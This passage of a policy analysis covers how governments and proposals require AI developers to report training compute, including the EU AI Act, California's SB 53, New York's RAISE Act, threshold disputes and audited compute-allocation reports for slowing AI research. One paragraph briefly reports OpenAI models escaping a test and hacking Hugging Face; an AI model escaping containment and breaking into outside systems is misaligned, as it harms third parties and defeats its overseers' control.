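| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | None in the Act itself | – | – |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and owners of very large clusters | Training plans and cluster capacity, on a continuing basis | US Commerce Department | No |
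| Commerce Department rule (proposed 2024, never final) | Much the same companies | Current and planned runs and clusters, every quarter | US Commerce Department | No |

### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models in capability. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

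A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line, or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve chips long before a large run, so they usually know early. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP should send its notice when it settles the plan, rather than when the run passes the line a third of the way through. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Outsiders can learn from this list that a model is probably above 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much.

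The documentation duty applies to much smaller models, because the Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for general-purpose models. Their developers must record the compute used in training, the training time and the energy consumption, which they may estimate from the compute if they don't know it. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request these records, but developers don't have to send them otherwise. Open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk.

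The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, was published in July 2025 and includes a form for these records. The developer reports the model's training compute to the AI Office to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. For Llama 3.1 405B, the AI Office would see 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a national authority would see 10^25. The developer also reports energy use in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures. For inference, the developer states how many operations the model needs for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens.

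OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both have to show that their documentation meets the Act's requirements in some other way. Signatories agree to consider publishing some of what they record, but the code does not require them to publish any of it.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a misleading answer to a request for information. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also lets the Commission adopt binding methods for measuring what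 developers document, so it could make the rules for counting compute legally binding.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. As Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

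A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release. If a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning a few months later, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model even though the first was not. The statute does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or recomputation. The hypothetical project described earlier, which totals between 7 and 19 × 10^25 FLOP depending on the counting rules, could fall on either side of California's threshold.

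New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two laws. They match on compute, since both add the compute used in later training to that of the original run.

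It is unclear how this applies to companies that start from somebody else's model. Suppose a small firm downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^23 FLOP. The resulting model is above the threshold. But the amended text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, and this firm used only 10^23 FLOP. It would seem to have no duties, and California's definition has almost the same wording.

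Most of California's requirements apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, but they don't have to include compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar report in New York, where the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make further rules and could perhaps ask for compute figures. For now, Davis Polk lists disclosure filings, risk management documents and incident reports as the main things New York will require.

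California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, as well as assessments of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The Legislature exempted both from the state's public records law, so even if a company mentioned its compute in either, a journalist could not obtain the figure through a records request.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It is odd that a law with that purpose doesn't require developers to report their compute totals, since any developer near the compute threshold already has to calculate its total to find out whether the law applies. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

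Pressure to change SB 53 grew in 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the law. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. The threshold is probably only part of the explanation. Most of the incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody might have gone unreported even if the model had been ten times larger.

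OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published its own recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. It does not propose publishing training compute. If the baseline standards applied to every company, the 10^26 threshold would matter less. SB 53 assigns the state's Department of Technology to advise lawmakers on how to update the law's scope as the technology changes (California Legislature, 2025, *Senate Third Reading SB 53*).

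On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports, open to independent verification, on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would cover whole companies, not individual models. Lawmakers will consider the bill in the session that starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

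### Federal rules and bills

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a national reporting system in the United States. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

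Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that peak takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or about half as many at their 8-bit speed. A cluster running at that peak could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have listed every training run above 10^26 FLOP and every large cluster, whether under way or planned for the next six months, and answered the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

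Congress has not replaced it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release and to give the department information about the models on request.

A bill written by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress in October 2026. It would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft would also override some of the state laws described above, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

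### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the change may affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. If Anthropic does train more efficiently than they do, more of its models would be newly covered, which McCandlish considered reasonable.

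David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argues that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, so the rules would cover developers of much less capable systems. He also argues that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms, so the rules could protect the companies they were meant to restrain. In an October post, Sacks had said that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

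Some arithmetic supports the prediction. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in four years. Reflection AI's Beam may already be close to the threshold, if its reinforcement learning used about twice as much compute as its pretraining.

The premise about leading models looks weaker. If most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic says, a threshold near 10^27 would exclude models that Sacks would presumably call frontier models, and even California's threshold excludes some of them. A revenue condition like California's $500 million would address most of the concern about small firms without changing the compute threshold. Anthropic's recommendation, which is for large developers, is consistent with this approach.

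### Compute as a trigger

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that compute combines properties that no other measure does. It rises with capability, and so with the potential for harm. Developers can calculate it before training starts, at almost no cost, and outsiders can partly check the figure against chips and bills. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

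They wanted to use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Test results would then determine which safeguards a developer must put in place. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, defends the same two-stage system on behalf of start-ups. Without a filter, a regulator would have to require expensive tests of every new model. Alternatives such as the number of users are worse predictors of capability, and a regulator can measure many of them only after release, when it may be too late.

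Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, scored well below Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the following year. By the standard formula, Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 used by Falcon 180B.

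Hooker gives several reasons for such reversals. Better data and fine-tuning improve performance with little extra compute, and a model that can search the web or work through a problem at length improves without further training. Scaling laws predict a model's loss well but its abilities poorly, so nobody can say what becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26. A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unfairly. A model that covers many languages needs more compute than an English-only one, though it may be no more dangerous. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much the same case to lawmakers, and both documents recommend thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk.

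Gavin Newsom took a similar view in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and questioned whether cost and computation should decide which models to regulate. A year later he signed SB 53, with its 10^26 threshold. Critics of compute thresholds have struggled to find a replacement that works before training begins.

The Claude models are a good test of both positions. Two of Heim and Koessler's claims hold up well, since Anthropic could still have calculated its compute early and cheaply. The correlation between compute and capability has weakened. Transformer had suggested setting a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to use, on the assumption that new dangers would appear first in models of unprecedented size. But some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 probably used less compute than several older models.

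This does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more than 10^26, and McCandlish called compute an important foundation of AI research. A filter can also work without a perfect correlation, as long as it misses few dangerous models. It can catch many harmless ones if the next step is easy for developers. A threshold of 10^26 now seems to fail that test, but 10^25 would pass for the time being if the resulting duty were modest, such as testing the model. If every model above the threshold also needed outside auditors and a long compliance programme, catching harmless models would burden their developers heavily, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

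Hooker's paper predicted the problem well, but one of its remedies, a threshold that moves with the largest runs, might have made things worse. That threshold would have risen as other companies used more compute. If the largest run of the year took 10^27 FLOP and the rules covered every model within a factor of ten of it, the threshold would again be 10^26 FLOP and would miss the same Claude models. A threshold has to fall as methods improve, even while the largest runs grow. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by itself, but California's lawmakers would have to pass a new law to change theirs.

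### How many models a fixed line will cover

A low compute threshold becomes harder to administer as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For a 10^26 threshold, the median is 81. In April 2025, when the forecast was written, about 30 public models exceeded the lower threshold and two exceeded the higher one. Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more models than the year before.

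Their method starts from the total computing power available for AI and works down to individual models:

1. Compute for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction, and 6.3, from past training runs, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
2. Training publicly released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years. Experiments, inference and everything else take the rest.
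3. The largest run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. Developers divide training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The second assumption, 40%, now looks too high. The estimate mentioned earlier is that final training runs use 10–23% of research computing at three leading companies. Their share of all computing would be lower still, because some chips serve customers. If the true share were 10%, companies would have a quarter as much training compute to divide among models. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that would push the forecast back by about a year.

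Kumar and Manning warn that their count differs from the set of models that the EU will regulate. The count includes Chinese models that never reach the European market, as well as image and video generators that the Act might not cover. It leaves out models that a second company modifies so heavily that the company takes on its own duties under the Act.

In a later projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI expected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Neither forecast accounts for Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure, which suggests that fewer models than forecast will exceed 10^26 FLOP. The number above 10^25 FLOP could be higher or lower than forecast, because companies might use the compute they save to train more medium-sized models.

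Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Under this threshold, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number, but the Claude example suggests that the threshold might not cover the right models.

### The same figure as information

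Most of this debate is about using compute to decide who has legal duties. A law could instead require companies to publish how much compute they use, so that researchers and the public can follow the technology. Some of the objections would then be weaker.

| Objection | If compute triggers duties | If companies publish it as information |
|---|---|---|
| Small models can be very capable | Serious, because dangerous models escape the rules | A reason to publish, since the gap between compute and capability shows how efficient the methods are |
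| A fixed line goes out of date | Serious | Does not apply if revenue decides who must report |
| Companies may count low near the line | Serious, because 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 have different legal effects | Minor, because a 2% difference hardly changes a trend |
| Compliance burdens small firms | Depends on the duties | Minor, because the developer already has the records |
| Counting rules differ | Serious | Equally serious, because readers cannot compare the figures |
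| Competitors learn from the figure | Minor if the regulator keeps it confidential | A real cost |

In Hooker's example of Falcon and Llama, a regulator who set a compute threshold between the two models would cover the weaker one and miss the stronger one. But a researcher who wants to measure how fast methods are improving needs both models' compute figures.

A reporting duty that began at a compute threshold would serve forecasters badly. As methods improved, efficient models would fall below the threshold and drop out of the data, and the remaining sample would make progress look more dependent on compute than it was. A threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of the 2026 Claude models, which a duty based on company revenue would still cover.

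Lawmakers could get such figures with small changes to existing rules. California and New York could add one line to the report that developers must publish with each new frontier model, and extend the requirement to every model from a company above the revenue limit. The EU already has the right to see a two-digit figure, and its form includes a rounded version for national authorities. Competitors would learn little from the rounded version, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so the Commission would probably need the companies' consent or a change in the law to publish it.

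## How a whole company's compute could be reported

Even a law that covered every model from every large developer would count only the work behind finished models. AI companies use most of their research compute on experiments, abandoned models and other work that isn't counted in any model's total. A compute allocation disclosure would include that work, because it reports how a company divides all its compute among its uses. Regular reports of this kind are still a proposal, but outside estimates and company accounts give a rough idea of the figures.

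### How much one model's total leaves out

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on cloud computing in 2024, when the company owned few chips of its own.

| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

If OpenAI had published an exact total for every model it released, those totals would have accounted for about 7% of its spending on compute.

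The estimate has some weak points. The overall figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of the year. Journalists reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. Over three years, research and development would come to $6 billion instead of $5 billion. The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

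Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The upper figure is more than twice the estimate for all the models combined, but it would still be less than a quarter of the research and development total.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.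 Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, so three companies are too few to tell whether it is generally right.

These are shares of spending, and shares of operations could differ. Chips tend to be busier in a final run than in experiments, which involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If final runs accounted for 10% of spending and ran at 35% utilisation, while everything else ran at 15%, the final runs would perform 21% of the operations.

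A model's total compute can move in the opposite direction to the company's compute. According to Epoch AI's estimates, this happened when OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

### What financial accounts add

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives firmer figures. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the annual rate at close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that OpenAI started from a higher level and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

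Spending is an unreliable guide to compute. TMTPost notes that Anthropic's $9.9 billion includes $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. If the premium were 50%, the same chips would have cost about $8.2 billion under multi-year contracts. An analyst who compared this quarter's spending with an earlier quarter's would mistake some of the price difference for extra compute.

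Even the headline figures are easy to misread. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes Anthropic's $23.3 billion loss in that quarter largely to computing costs. But the company's $17 billion in revenue more than covered the $9.9 billion, so most of the loss seems to have another cause. Anthropic also expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mainly on infrastructure, but that figure doesn't show how much will go to research and how much to customers.

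Analysts who count chips instead of dollars face the same difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

### From a log of jobs to a published report

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen described how a company could produce the missing breakdown. The company would start with a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would list the GPU-hours, chip type and period, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

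| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the data feeds into training |
| Using models inside the company | The account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the data feeds into training, and any research jobs launched |
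| Monitoring | Who owns the monitor, its model, the number of tokens, and the work it checks |

The log would also keep transcripts of the models' inputs and outputs, except where the company has promised a customer not to store them. The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start experiments themselves. If an agent writes code for an hour and then launches a training run, the company could trace both to the same research project.

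A log is much less useful if it omits the type of chip. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page reports that its computing cluster delivered about 810,000 GPU-hours in the year to date. The cluster's software recorded that a job used a GPU but not which type, so the university can only estimate what the same computing would have cost to rent.

The next step is to convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The simplest method is to divide each chip's peak speed by that of the H100. The table does this for an invented company that runs 10,000 chips of each of three types for two weeks, or 336 hours.

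| Chip | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents per chip | GPU-hours | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 2.28 | 3.36 million | 7.64 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 trillion | 1 | 3.36 million | 3.36 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 650 trillion | 0.66 | 3.36 million | 2.21 million |
| **Total** | | | **10.08 million** | **13.21 million** |

If the company gives its researchers all the B200s and uses the other chips to serve customers, research takes 33% of the GPU-hours but 58% of the H100-equivalent hours. The second share depends on which peak speed the company uses to compare the chips. The B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. If the company used each chip's fastest number format, a B200 would count as about 4.5 H100s and the research share would rise to 73%.

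Such differences arise easily. In a study of the US National AI Research Resource pilot, for example, CSET converted about 29,000 GPUs, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised systems into roughly 5,000 H100s. Their combined speed was 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so CSET must have counted about 754 trillion FLOP/s per H100, which is close to the peak of a slower version of the chip. At 989 trillion, the total would have been about 3,800 H100s. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would let readers redo the calculation.

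The company then uses a mixture of AI systems and human reviewers to classify each job, mainly by whether it improves AI capabilities. Capabilities research includes experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and training more capable models. It also includes running models inside the company to support any of this work, for example as coding agents or to generate outputs for reinforcement learning.

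Chips that are switched off or unused have their own category, which includes spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. Even a small share of idle chips can represent a lot of compute. If 7% of a company's million H100s were idle, those 70,000 chips could perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks at 40% utilisation, almost as much as the whole training of Llama 3.1 405B. An auditor would therefore want evidence that the chips reported as idle were not in use.

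Dean and Larsen give two invented reports as examples, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Category | Full speed | Slower development |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
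| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Both reports count customer use that feeds training as a contribution to capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66% in the first and 20% in the second.

The company would publish such a report every two weeks or so, and an independent auditor would check it. The company would also publish its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move it somewhere with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

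Reporting every two weeks would show a change soon after it happens, but it could also let rivals see when a large training run began and ended. Monthly reporting would make those dates a little harder to work out.

Percentages alone could mislead readers about a fast-growing company. Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending has, while it cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 20%. If it started with 100 units of compute, the amount used for research would still grow by a quarter, from 64 units to 80. The report should therefore also give the total in H100-equivalent hours, though a company would probably rather keep that number private.

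### Who decides what counts as capabilities research

Under this proposal, the company makes the first decision and the auditor checks it. The company's incentives depend on how the report is used. A company that has promised to limit capabilities research will want to label doubtful projects as something else. A company that has made no such promise might still do so to look more responsible.

Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as other research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category actually went to improving capabilities, there is a 96% chance that the sample would include at least one capabilities project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. A reader or auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description, which may be hard when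 the company wrote it.

They admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute that it reports as something else. This standard is reasonable for enforcing a limit at one company but less satisfactory for comparing companies. If one company counts a team of coding agents as research and another counts it as general office use, readers may mistake a difference in labels for a difference in priorities. Ranking companies by their compute reports would require shared definitions from an outside body, as financial accounts have.

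Safety work that also improves capabilities is the hardest case. For example, one team might build a test for dangerous hacking skills, and another might use it to train a model to program better. Dean and Larsen count work with both effects as capabilities research. This closes a loophole, but under a strict limit it also makes such work compete with ordinary capabilities research. If the limit is 15% and a project with both benefits needs 3%, the company has to take that 3% from other research or drop the project. It may well choose to drop the project, even if the work would have made its models much safer.

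The opposite problem would arise if a regulator required companies to use a minimum share of compute for safety. Companies would then want to classify as much mixed work as possible as safety research, and a broad definition of safety would let them meet the requirement without changing how they use compute.

A separate line for mixed work would help with both problems. A company could report 58% for capabilities research, 6% for mixed work and 4% for safety research alone. A regulator enforcing a limit on capabilities could then count the 6%, and one enforcing a minimum for safety could leave it out. The company and its auditor would still have to decide which projects were mixed, but not which of the two effects mattered more.

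### Whether a slowdown needs these reports

Dean and Larsen designed their report to support "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one. Dean and Larsen define it fairly specifically, as a limit on the share of compute that goes to capabilities. They estimate that limiting that share to 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

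Lifland argues that verified reports are necessary for almost any way of slowing AI development short of switching off the chips. Every such plan has to restrict something, even if the restriction applies only when a company fails to meet a safety requirement. A company could evade nearly any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is checking. To enforce the restriction, auditors have to know about all the company's chips and confirm what each group of them is doing. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments. He considers publication useful but not strictly necessary, since auditors could do this work confidentially.

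A regulator can enforce some rules with less information. It can stop a company from selling a model until outsiders have tested it, because a product on sale is visible to everyone. But this would not stop the company from using the model in its own research. A regulator could also limit the total number of chips by checking purchases, buildings and electricity supply, without knowing what the chips were used for. But this would restrict serving customers and safety research as much as any other use.

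Limits on very large training runs are an intermediate case. The table shows how many H100s a company would need to finish a run in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Share of a million-chip company |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 33% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 0.3% |

A company could hardly hide the largest run from its cloud provider or from an inspector with access to its main data centres. The smallest run would need less than a twentieth of the idle chips in the earlier example. Since Anthropic built some of its leading 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a rule that covers only runs too large to hide would miss many important runs. Lifland's argument is therefore stronger than it would be if progress still depended on ever larger runs.

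Lifland also argues that limits on training runs are not enough. If researchers keep finding better methods while large runs are on hold, the unused improvements accumulate and could cause a sudden jump when training resumes. Other countries could also steal the improvements. Slowing this kind of progress means limiting experiments, which are small, numerous and easy to mix with other work. To enforce such limits, a regulator clearly needs a full classification of the company's compute.

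A rival approach restricts which models a company may use for research. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean compare limits on research compute with rules that make a company wait some months before its newest model can help with AI research. They rate the compute limits as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two because a limit slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later.

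To enforce a waiting period, an auditor would need to know which model ran on which chips and whether it ran for customers or for the company's researchers, all of which the log would contain. The auditor would not need to know whether each experiment improved capabilities or safety, which is the most disputed part of the classification.

Lifland's argument is therefore stronger support for a complete record of chips and jobs than for any particular set of percentages. Almost every plan would need that record, so a company could start with it while outsiders continued to argue about how to define capabilities research.

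Even with better categories, reports from individual companies would also cover only the compute those companies use. Epoch AI says that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If only those companies reported, the rest would go unreported.

### Measuring how much AI research AI does

Similar data could also show how far AI companies have automated their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, three of which depend directly on compute.

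The measure closest to Dean and Larsen's report is how compute, in FLOP, is divided among pretraining, later training stages, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. If AI systems take over more of the research, internal inference should grow, especially relative to inference for customers. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of automation from the company's general growth.

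Dean and Larsen's categories could hide such a change. Suppose a company cuts experiments from 40% of its compute to 25% and raises AI research agents from 10% to 25%. Both count as capabilities research, so the published share would stay the same even though AI agents were now doing much more of the work. Chan and colleagues' categories would show the shift, but they don't separate safety research from capabilities research. A report that did both would need to split the compute for each stage of the work according to its aim.

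The second measure is the capital share of research spending:

Capital share = research compute costs / total research spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If AI systems replaced some of the researchers, the share should rise. It would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company trained a larger model, so Chan and colleagues advise reading it together with the compute distribution. Companies can easily calculate the share from their accounts, but outsiders often can't. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs when it broke down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

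The third measure is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, measured by the compute needed to reach a given score on a test. A sustained increase in this gain could be a sign that AI is speeding up research, although better data or scaling could also explain it.

Chan and colleagues expect companies to already have most of the data on how they distribute compute, because companies track compute closely to control costs. The main work would be sorting the data into categories. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive and recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Dean and Larsen want each company's figures published because they aim to let rivals and the public trust a company that says it is slowing down, which industry-wide figures can't do.

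In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework with an aim closer to that of Chan and colleagues. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in that work. Compute figures would help with this only if they separated AI agents doing research from training runs and experiments, rather than giving a single total for capabilities research.

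### Who has agreed to report

No AI company appears to have agreed to publish regular, independently audited reports of how it divides its compute. Anthropic has come closest with the snapshot it published in September 2026. A single snapshot can't show a trend, and the company can choose when to publish the next one. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute because they were listing their shares, and neither has promised anything like a fortnightly breakdown.

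If California passes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), the bill's monthly reporting requirement may determine how the largest companies report their compute. Data Governance Signal lists the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, among the sponsors. The bill would also limit the share of compute that a company may use for research on its most advanced AI, but it does not yet specify the percentage. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

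Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but criticise how it measures compute. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company could pick the method, and assign its chips, to make research's share look as small as possible. Companies with many types of chip would have the most freedom to do this. In the invented company above, the research share was 33%, 58% or 73% depending on the conversion, so a 50% limit could be easy to meet under one conversion and impossible to meet without large cuts under another.

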